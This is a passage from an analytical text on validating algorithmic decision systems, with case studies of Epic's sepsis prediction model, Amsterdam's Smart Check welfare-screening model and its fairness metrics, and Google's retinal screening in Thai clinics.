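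The AUROC was 0.63. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model's sensitivity was 33% and its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis for whom it correctly stayed silent, was 83%. Per 1,000 hospital stays, with rounding so that the totals add up, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
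| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Of the model's 181 alerts, 159 were false, and it missed 44 of the 66 sepsis cases. A random selection of 181 hospital stays would have included about 12 sepsis cases, so the model found only about ten more.

Most of the 22 patients it did find were already getting treatment. The model found sepsis that doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics in only about five per 1,000 patients, or 183 people over the whole study. An alert might have saved some of them, but staff would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each of the 183, and people who get many false alarms start to ignore the real ones.

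Epic replied that the researchers had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals should do before they use the model. It also said that Michigan's threshold was low and suited a team that wanted to flag more patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. The threshold came from the range Epic recommended. At a higher threshold, the model would have missed more than the two-thirds of cases it already missed, and its AUROC would not have improved, because AUROC summarises performance at every possible threshold. Epic's point about tuning was stronger, as later results showed.

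Raji and colleagues cite this validation as an example of insufficient testing, and add that the model "discriminated against" under-represented groups. The second claim looks like a misreading. The validation's main finding was poor discrimination in the statistical sense, meaning the model was bad at telling patients with sepsis from those without it.

### Why the developer's figures were higher

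Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The developers had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. They had also dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at about the time they recognised it. The test had poor construct validity for a hospital that wanted to find the cases its doctors were missing.

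In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much the later scores affected the results. They calculated the results three times for 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, each time leaving out more of those scores.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
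| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model looks excellent in the first row but is no better than chance in the last. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. An alert triggered this way is correct but gives the doctor no new information.

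Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC was 0.60 in the second comparison and 0.51 in the third, so it did about as well as the commercial product before patients met the criteria and slightly better before treatment.

Part of the drop in the last row could be because any model has less data early in a stay. The researchers compared patients with similar amounts of data and still found a drop, though it was smaller where more data was available. The study covered a single hospital, but results elsewhere were also poor. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the Epic model in two county emergency departments and found a median warning time of zero minutes (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024).

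Patel and colleagues pooled results from 11 sites and got an AUROC of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Other Epic products did better. The company's index of general deterioration, for example, had a pooled AUROC of 0.79, almost exactly what Epic had reported. A buyer therefore can't assume that a provider's figures are either inflated or accurate.

### The second version

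Epic began work on a new sepsis model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it had also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition based on infection and organ damage (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The new model uses a more flexible statistical method, and hospitals can tune it using data from their own past patients.

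*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had tuned the model first. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly matching Epic's own figures, while the old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the researchers set the threshold so that the new model found 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of its alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

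These results mean that for every 1,000 visits at Michigan, the new model would find 25 of 41 sepsis cases and raise about 163 false alerts. The old version raised about as many false alerts in 2019 but caught a much smaller share of cases. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The newer study also left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Those patients became ill within an hour of arrival, before they had a blood count, and the model's scores are unreliable without one.

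Under the version of Sepsis-3 that the researchers used, a case counts only if doctors ordered both cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, those orders can help the case meet the definition, and the alert is then counted as correct. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed after the launch, which makes a large effect unlikely.

The differences among the four sites are a strong argument for local testing. To find 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients.

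Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations were using the new version as of August 2025, and that more than 100 still used the original. By then, researchers had been publishing evidence against the original for four years.

### Predicting what people will do

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then use the prediction to make decisions about that person. They think better testing is not enough for these systems. Examples include software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, a family will mistreat a child or an applicant will do well in a job. Software that applies fixed eligibility rules for a benefit does not count, because it predicts nothing.

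The researchers found 47 such systems and studied eight in detail. They raise seven objections and report at least partial evidence for each objection in all eight cases. Two of them, that developers predict a poor substitute for what they care about and that accuracy differs between groups, are familiar from American health programmes that used costs to measure medical need. The other five are:

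- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court may set higher bail because it expects a defendant to reoffend, and the higher bail may itself make reoffending more likely.
- The data may come from somewhere else. Developers built one American pretrial tool on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so the tool's thresholds lead courts to detain too many people.
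- Much of a person's future is unpredictable, because it depends on things that have not happened yet.
- People need a way to contest decisions, and proper appeals use up the staff time that the system was supposed to save.
- People adapt. One proposed score would have allocated kidneys by how long patients would live after a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason to let their kidneys fail while they were young.

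Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show how they avoid these flaws. The abstract of the 2024 journal version says, slightly more mildly, that the flaws cause the approach "to fail on its own terms".

The first objection would hold even if the predictions were perfectly accurate. Knowing that a student is likely to drop out does not tell a college whether to offer money, tutoring or neither, and the college would need a different kind of study to find out. Defenders of prediction sometimes compare these decisions to taking an umbrella, where a forecast is enough because carrying the umbrella does not affect the rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no real decision about people that works this way.

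Their use of Epic's sepsis model, which had an AUROC of 0.63, weakens their case for unpredictability. The second version did much better, so a good part of the original problem lay in the model's design. Sepsis also develops within hours and leaves traces in the blood, so it is a poor guide to predicting social outcomes, such as what a defendant will do over the next two years.

The best reply to Wang and colleagues is that somebody has to make these decisions anyway, and people may predict worse than a model. They acknowledge that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) cites comparisons of human and statistical prediction going back to a 1928 study of parole in Illinois. A large meta-analysis from 2006 found that statistical methods were modestly more accurate than clinicians on average. If a city rejects a flawed model,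 it keeps caseworkers whose error rate nobody has measured. It seems inconsistent to require the developer to prove that the model works without also testing the existing process.

This is a good argument for comparing the two, but it doesn't show that machine learning should be chosen. Much of the older research tested short formulas, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that on a range of tasks a well-designed formula, simple enough to work out by hand, is about as accurate as machine learning. A formula is also much easier to explain and contest. Some of the seven objections have nothing to do with accuracy, so a model could be more accurate than every caseworker and still recommend the wrong kind of help. The burden of proof should probably grow with the harm a wrong decision can do, and a model should probably have to outperform both the staff and a simple formula.

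### What to require before an ethical assessment

Some ethical questions must be answered before any testing. Nobody should pay to validate software that tries to detect criminality from faces, and even a trial on old records needs a lawful basis for using them. But a deployer can postpone a detailed review of fairness, explanations and oversight until it knows that the system does something useful. Before that review, the deployer should ask for five things.

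1. A stated task. "Predict sepsis" is too vague, because Epic and the Michigan researchers could both say that this was what they were measuring. "Alert a nurse to patients who will develop sepsis within 12 hours and whom nobody has begun to treat" specifies the user, the time limit and the cases to count. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, offer questions for this stage, about whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it.

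2. A simple baseline. The deployer should compare the system with what its staff already achieve and with a short formula or checklist. The comparison can be humbling: Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, failed to beat the city's caseworkers.

3. Local validation. A hospital can run the model on its own patients with the alerts switched off and compare the scores with what happened. This takes more data than people expect. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, it needs roughly 370 patients with sepsis. If 4% of patients develop it, that means more than 9,000 stays, which could take a small hospital several years. Small hospitals could pool their results with similar ones nearby, though a pooled figure would hide differences between them.

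4. A named benefit. For a sepsis model this might be earlier antibiotics or fewer deaths. Accuracy alone does not guarantee either. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the first Epic model brought no improvement in how soon patients got antibiotics. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the second version saves lives. Only a trial with staff can settle that, but the deployer should name the benefit early, so that the trial measures it.

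5. A result that would stop the project. The deployer should write this down before it sees any data, when nobody yet has a launch date to defend. A hospital might decide to drop the model if it finds fewer than half of untreated cases, or if more than nine alerts in ten are false. Raji and colleagues describe a pilot of facial recognition by New York's transport authority that had a reported error rate of 100%. The authority went ahead with the programme anyway.

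## Choosing and testing a fairness criterion: Amsterdam's welfare screening model

Before testing whether a system is fair, a deployer has to decide what fairness means for that system. Amsterdam made this choice openly for Smart Check, a machine learning model that flagged welfare applications for closer review. The first version of the model did not meet the city's chosen definition. The city adjusted the model until it did, but bias returned when the city tried it on real applicants.

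The case is unusually well documented because the city shared its models and papers with journalists and ran their tests on data that privacy law barred it from sharing. The main sources are a technical analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and a longer narrative it produced with two other newsrooms, *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025).

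### What the city wanted

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. In 2019 the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

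Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021 and investigated those with the highest scores. The model appeared to discriminate by gender and by language skill, which can stand in for ethnicity, according to *Rotterdam Risk Score*. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often. A local audit of Rotterdam's algorithms found that some officials paid attention to ethical principles but that this was not widespread, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. Amsterdam wanted to show that a city could do better.

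In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. The applicant waits for money in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check, a model the city began to design in 2019, was meant to replace the caseworker's first screening.

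The city wanted to investigate fewer people while finding errors in a larger share of those cases, to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and to do better than its caseworkers. It was not trying to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that officials wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. They projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

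### The model and its training data

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postal codes that can reveal them indirectly. The model scored each application between 0 and 1 and sent those scoring above 0.56 to investigators.

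The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. One problem was that the training labels came from investigators' judgments about which applications had been worth investigating, and the city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation. If investigators had been harsher on one group, the model could learn the same bias. Fairness formulas can't be used to detect this weakness in construct validity because they rely on the same labels.

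The other problem was that the file contained only people whom somebody had already chosen to investigate. More than half of its cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The model was trained on very few of the ordinary applications that make up most of the office's work.

### Consultation and a refusal

The city assessed data protection, human rights and AI risks, and gave staff instructions and training to keep them from trusting the model too much. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city also relied on a framework from the national audit office. The city did more than some national bodies had done. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) found, for example, that the police did not check their crime-forecasting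 system for bias.

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. Members persuaded staff to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running every application through an algorithm was disproportionate.

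The city went ahead anyway. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. The city's research platform, Open Research Amsterdam, later credited the council with "valuable input".

People outside the council probably shared its distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, in which benefit recipients were more sceptical of AI in welfare decisions than other people. Those who did not receive benefits, a group that includes most officials who design welfare models, overestimated recipients' trust even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

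Elected politicians had even less say. Members of the city council heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### Four ways to measure the same model

Lighthouse Reports calculated four fairness measures for the city's first model, comparing applicants without Dutch nationality to those with it.

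| Measure | What it counts | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | People the model flags, out of everyone in the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, out of all flags in the group | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, out of everyone in the group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, out of people whose applications need no investigation | 43.88% | 25.86% |

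All four figures are correct, but they point to bias against different groups. Three make the model look biased against non-Dutch applicants. The fourth, the false discovery rate, makes it look biased against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong.

Each group's base rate, at least according to the labels, can also be calculated from these measures. The false positive share and the false positive rate have the same numerator but different denominators, so dividing the first by the second gives the share of the group that needed no investigation. For non-Dutch applicants this is 17.68 / 43.88, or about 40%, so their base rate is about 60%. For Dutch applicants it is 13.70 / 25.86, or about 53%, so their base rate is about 47%.

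With the base rates, one can reconstruct what happened to 1,000 people in each group:

| | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Rightly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch | 354 | 177 | 243 | 226 |
| Dutch | 209 | 137 | 261 | 393 |

Among applications that warranted investigation, the model flagged 59% of those from non-Dutch people and 44% of those from Dutch people. It was therefore more likely to miss such an application from a Dutch person, a difference that none of the four measures captures directly.

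Base rates of 60% and 47% are far too high for ordinary applicants. They are consistent with the file of past investigations, so they probably describe people whom caseworkers had already singled out. The difference between the two rates may be real, but it may also come from whom caseworkers chose to investigate or how investigators labelled what they found.

### Why the city chose the false positive share

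The city explained its method in *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), which includes a decision tree from researchers in Chicago. A team that followed the tree for Smart Check would answer these questions:

1. Should the groups have equal flag rates or equal errors? The city was concerned about errors.
2. Does the team trust the labels? The tree continues to the error measures only if the answer is yes.
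3. Does the system punish or assist? An investigation can hurt people, so the errors that matter most are the wrong flags.
4. Whom does the team want to protect? It can choose everyone in the group, the people flagged, or the people who did nothing wrong.

The options in the last choice lead, in order, to the false positive share, the false discovery rate and the false positive rate. Amsterdam chose the false positive share, which spreads the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

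This was a defensible choice, and the false positive share is also easier to calculate, because a city has to investigate only the people the model flagged. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the people it didn't flag had sound applications, and nobody checks those applications thoroughly.

The city's choice of false positive share had a drawback. If a group has many faulty applications and few sound ones, the model could wrongly flag most of the sound ones and still have a low false positive share, because they make up so little of the group. An honest applicant in that group would have good reason to find this unfair. The false positive rate describes that applicant's risk better, and the first model's gap on that measure was much larger, at 70% in relative terms compared with 29% for false positive share.

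The answer to the second question should have been more doubtful than it seems to have been. According to the handbook, teams can generally trust the labels in most datasets, but the city conceded that its own were subjective. A team that answers "no" has to look for another approach, such as testing whether the result would change if the applicant's nationality were different. That is hard to do well, so teams have an incentive to answer "yes".

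The handbook also has some plain mistakes. It calls the flag rate "positive predictive value", and its formula for a measure called equalized odds is the formula for precision. Smart Check relied on neither, but a team that copied the formulas would report the wrong quantity.

### What cannot be equal at the same time

Mathematicians have shown that some definitions of fairness conflict, but people often cite this result more broadly than it holds. If two groups have different base rates, neither of them 0% or 100%, and a system makes some correct and some incorrect flags in each group, then at least one of its sensitivity, false positive rate and false discovery rate must differ between the groups.

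The proof is short. With sensitivity *s*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*, the ratio of wrong flags to right flags in a group is

(*f* / *s*) × ((1 − *b*) / *b*).

If *s* and *f* are the same in both groups, so is the first factor. The second factor differs because the base rates differ, so the ratio and the false discovery rate differ too. Suppose a model flags 50% of faulty applications and 30% of sound ones in both groups. With the base rates above, 29% of its flags on non-Dutch people would be wrong, compared with 40% of its flags on Dutch people.

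The theorem doesn't rule out every combination of measures. The city's measure is the flag rate multiplied by the false discovery rate, so if those two are equal across groups, the false positive share is equal as well. For example, if a model flagged 40% of each group and 35% of the flags in each were wrong, it would wrongly flag 14% of each group and satisfy three of the four measures at once.

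With base rates of 60% and 47%, however, this model would detect 43% of the faulty applications from non-Dutch people and 55% of those from Dutch people. It would also wrongly flag 35% of the non-Dutch people and 26% of the Dutch people whose applications were sound.

Lighthouse Reports is right that equal flag rates, false discovery rates and false positive rates cannot all coexist here. But it also claims that when base rates differ, reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another, which the theorem does not support. A model that is unfair in several ways can often improve on some measures without getting worse on the others.

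A crude example with the first model shows this. If the city had cancelled one in five of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random, the gaps would have changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Gap between the groups | First model | After cancelling one in five non-Dutch flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 18.5 | 7.9 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 0.4 |
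| False positive rate | 18.0 | 9.2 |
| Sensitivity | 14.8 | 3.0 |

Cancelling flags by nationality would not have widened any gap. No welfare office should do this, and the city would have found fewer faulty applications, but it shows that a trade-off is not mathematically unavoidable until a model is close to equal on several measures. Amsterdam did face a real trade-off, because the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially when the city narrowed the gap on its chosen measure. Deployers should check each model for such a trade-off, since the theorem alone is not enough to predict or justify one.

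### Reweighting the data

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

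The analysts ran the same test on their caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern of errors, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than people of other nationalities.

The team knew the project would not survive unless it corrected the model, so it used reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. To illustrate the usual method, suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are labelled "investigation-worthy". The analyst weights the cases so that the model learns as though the rate were 50% in both groups.

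| | Cases in the file | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, not worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

In the weighted file, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model gains less from features that happen to reveal nationality. Amsterdam's weights went in these same directions. Weighting leaves the applicants' records unchanged, and the finished model doesn't need nationality as an input.

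On the city's test data, the method made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. De Koning, who joined after the reweighting, recalled that the project could continue "because it was fair".

But the correction covered only nationality. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other people widened. The city did not notice the second problem because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials in writing that a model that is fair to migrants on average might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postal codes.

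De Ree's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* describes a master's thesis that Joosje Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in 2020. Goedhart concluded that fairness formulas "don't always deliver on their promises", that the quality of the data matters more, and that organisations should always monitor the results.

### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. A flag could now lead to an investigation, although employees still made each decision. One member of the enforcement staff checked whether the flag made sense, another investigated, and a third person from a different department decided on the benefit.

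In the pilot, the model increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce. The applications it flagged turned out to be faulty about as often as those flagged by caseworkers. Bias also reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the project. The city later put its spending at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and cautioned that this was only an estimate because many of its own staff had worked on the project.

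The sources give different dates for the pilot and the final decision. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, while the Algorithm Register gives April to July and an end date in September. The Pulitzer Center writes that officials had set March as the start. Lighthouse Reports' summary of the project, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, puts the final decision in autumn 2024, which conflicts with the organization's technical analysis and the announcement to the council.

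Sources also disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register's description is closer to the Lighthouse account, since enforcement staff checked the flagged cases and other employees handled the rest and could pass a case on. If nobody screened the same applications in parallel, the finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers rests on a comparison with their earlier work on other applicants. That would make the finding less certain, though still disappointing.

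The register entry was last changed in September 2025 and lists Smart Check as out of use. It still includes the claims that the model can judge which applications need investigation better than staff can, and that it treats groups more equally than the existing process.

### What a score of 0.56 meant in practice

The unusual training data can explain much of the increase in investigations. A model trained on data in which half the cases are positive will predict that about half of future cases are positive too. The true share among ordinary applicants is far lower, so their scores will be too high.

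The size of the effect is easy to illustrate under three assumptions. First, among cases like those in the training file, a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that an application was worth investigating. Second, exactly half the applications in the file were worth investigating, compared with 7% of live applications. Third, the applications worth investigating in the file resembled such applications in general, and the same was true of the rest, so only the proportions of the two groups differed.

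This calculation uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 56% chance is odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. The odds of a faulty application were 1 in the training file and 0.07 / 0.93, or 0.075, among live applicants. Multiplying 1.27 by 0.075 gives odds of 0.096, so under these assumptions an applicant who scored just above the threshold had about a 9% chance of having a faulty application. To flag only people who were more likely than not to have one, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93.

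The true figure could easily be lower, because the 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and more than half of investigations found nothing. If only 3% of applications warranted investigation, the same score would mean a chance of about 4%. The third assumption is also doubtful, because the sound applications in the file had looked suspicious enough to be investigated. Ordinary sound applications should look less suspicious and get lower scores, which would partly protect those applicants.

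Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed this problem by raising the threshold, and that seems right as far as the number of investigations is concerned. Lighthouse Reports finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

The new mix of cases does not obviously explain the reversal. The false positive share depends on the base rate, so a model that passes on one population can fail on another even if it treats every kind of applicant the same as before. Suppose the reweighted model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group in a file where the base rate was 60% for non-Dutch people and 47% for Dutch people. Its false positive rates would then have been 35% and 26%. If those rates held in live use and both groups had a base rate of 7%, the model would wrongly flag 33% of non-Dutch applicants and 25% of Dutch ones, whereas the pilot found a gap in the opposite direction.

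Something else must have contributed. The applicants may have changed in other ways, or the reweighting may have overcorrected in a way that did not show up in the test data. The model's errors in the pilot also resembled those of the caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals too. This may be a coincidence, but city employees also decided which flags were wrong, so a habit in how they judged finished investigations could have produced the same pattern whether the model or caseworkers did the screening.

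### Whether the pilot's bias could be chance

Lighthouse Reports gives the 22% difference between women and men without a confidence interval. Whether chance could explain it depends on how common wrong flags were. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about −1 to 5 percentage points, so there might have been no bias. If it wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, the interval would run from just above zero to 8 or 9 points, which is weak evidence of a real difference. These numbers are invented, but readers can replace them with the real aggregate counts, which Lighthouse Reports released with its code.

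Lighthouse Reports also compared eight overlapping groups, defined by gender, age, nationality and parenthood. With eight independent tests at the usual 5% level, a fair model would have a 34% chance of failing at least one. The combinations that worried de Zwart are even harder to test. A group making up 5% of the pilot would have had about 80 members, and if the model wrongly flagged eight of them, it would be impossible to tell whether this was a pattern or chance.

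The model's failure to reduce investigations was still reason enough for the city to stop, and the reversal appeared in most of the groups. But the standard that officials applied seems odd. De Koning said that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. No pilot, however large, could have shown that, because a test can only show that a difference is probably smaller than some amount.

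The city needed to decide in advance how large a difference between groups it would tolerate. Its handbook tells teams to agree on thresholds with stakeholders, but notes that there is no widely accepted way to set them. It mentions the American four-fifths rule, which suggests discrimination when a group's selection rate for something desirable is below 80% of the highest group's. If the city had adapted this rule to its own measure, the first model would have failed, because the Dutch share of wrong flags was 77% of the non-Dutch share. The gap between men and women in the pilot would have passed narrowly, at 82%. That may suggest 80% is too lenient for welfare investigations, but any agreed figure would have given the discussion in November 2023 a fixed reference point.

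The local audit office also raised this question, and the city replied in October 2023 with *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (City of Amsterdam, 2023). The auditors had found that the city's framework for managing algorithms dealt adequately with 49 of 61 relevant risks but needed to improve on bias. They advised the city's executive to make fairness decisions itself, and to discuss with the council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is unbiased. The executive agreed after the pilot had ended, and stopped Smart Check about six weeks later.

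### What people conclude from the case

Lighthouse Reports argues that the case shows the limits of responsible AI, because the city "followed every piece of advice in the Responsible AI playbook" and still got a biased and ineffective model. This is a little generous to the city, which overrode the only consulted group that represented the people affected, set no limit for acceptable bias, did not test for parenthood, and used a threshold suited to a very different population. A more diligent team could have avoided some of these mistakes with existing methods. The case is still strong evidence that a long list of assessments and approvals does not guarantee a sound model, since Deloitte and the others approved a project with these faults.

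The framework seems to have largely worked. Amsterdam tested its first model, compared it with caseworkers, tried the corrected version on a limited number of people and abandoned it when the results were bad. Rotterdam used its model for years without such a test. Amsterdam's pilot did, however, put some people through an investigation they would otherwise have avoided. The decision to stop was also partly political. Team members wanted about another year to refine the model, but Groot Wassink said he would have found the bias very difficult to justify to other parties. Even so, there would have been little to debate if the city had not measured the bias.

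De Zwart and the Participation Council think the model's purpose was wrong, so no result could have justified it. De Zwart's argument that a city cannot predict its citizens' future behaviour does not fit Smart Check very well, because the model estimated whether an application already submitted contained errors. The council's argument about proportion is stronger. If 97% of applications are free of fraud, even a fair and accurate model screens everyone to find a few fraudulent applications, although the city was also looking for innocent mistakes. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. A wrong flag from such a system might send someone an unnecessary letter, so the city could tolerate far more errors.

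Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, objects to the decision to stop because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council does not dispute the caseworkers' bias and says the council had always pointed it out.

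This objection is fair, and it shows that stopping an unfair system leaves the original problem unsolved. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times. But the objection does not mean the city should have kept the model, which was no better at finding errors and led to more investigations.

In a draft letter to the council from mid-2024, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, the City of Amsterdam wrote that it could not prevent bias entirely because everyone has some. It said that a second employee checks every decision, and announced a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would provide a sample of people whom nobody had selected for looking suspicious, which both Smart Check and the caseworkers lacked. This sample could show how often each group makes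 errors and how many of those errors the usual process misses. But if 3% of cases are faulty, a thousand random checks would find only about 30 errors, too few to compare groups closely, and would subject about 970 people with nothing wrong in their files to a check.

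## Trying the system in real use and monitoring it

Amsterdam's welfare model met the city's fairness definition on old applications but not on new ones. Other systems have passed their tests and then fallen short in use, and the model isn't always the cause.

Sometimes a system fails in use because of distribution shift, a change in the cases it handles, which can happen quickly. In a sampled week before the 2026 US midterm elections, about 0.51% of American conversations with the chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5% on Election Day. A test set that matched the earlier mix would have contained about a tenth as many questions about elections or voting as it needed to match Election Day use.

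A system can also fail because of the routine around it, for example if a nurse has no time to take a second photograph. Users may ask vague questions, ignore correct answers or trust wrong ones. The public may be using a different version from the one evaluators tested, because the provider has updated it or given it different instructions. Recent data can reveal that the cases have changed, but no test on stored data shows what nurses or voters will do.

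### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google developed a deep learning system that checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied how nurses in 11 Thai clinics used it (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The team visited regularly over eight months, watched eye screenings and interviewed the nurses (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020).

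The system sensibly rejected photographs in which blur or darkness might hide part of the eye, but lighting varied between clinics and nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour. It rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to Fudzilla. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39%, and reports that poor internet connections and disrupted routines also affected the screening.

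A developer who leaves rejected images out of the calculation can report high accuracy for a system that often gives no answer. Suppose a system detects 90% of disease cases in the images it accepts, but rejects a fifth of images from sick and healthy patients alike. On its own, it detects only 72% of all cases. A buyer should therefore also ask what share of patients get a result.

Under the original protocol, patients with unreadable images were automatically referred to an ophthalmologist. Some made an unnecessary journey, missed work and worried about a disease they might not have. The researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists first reviewed the image alongside the patient's records. When the system did produce a result, it could make nurses confident enough to refer a patient immediately.

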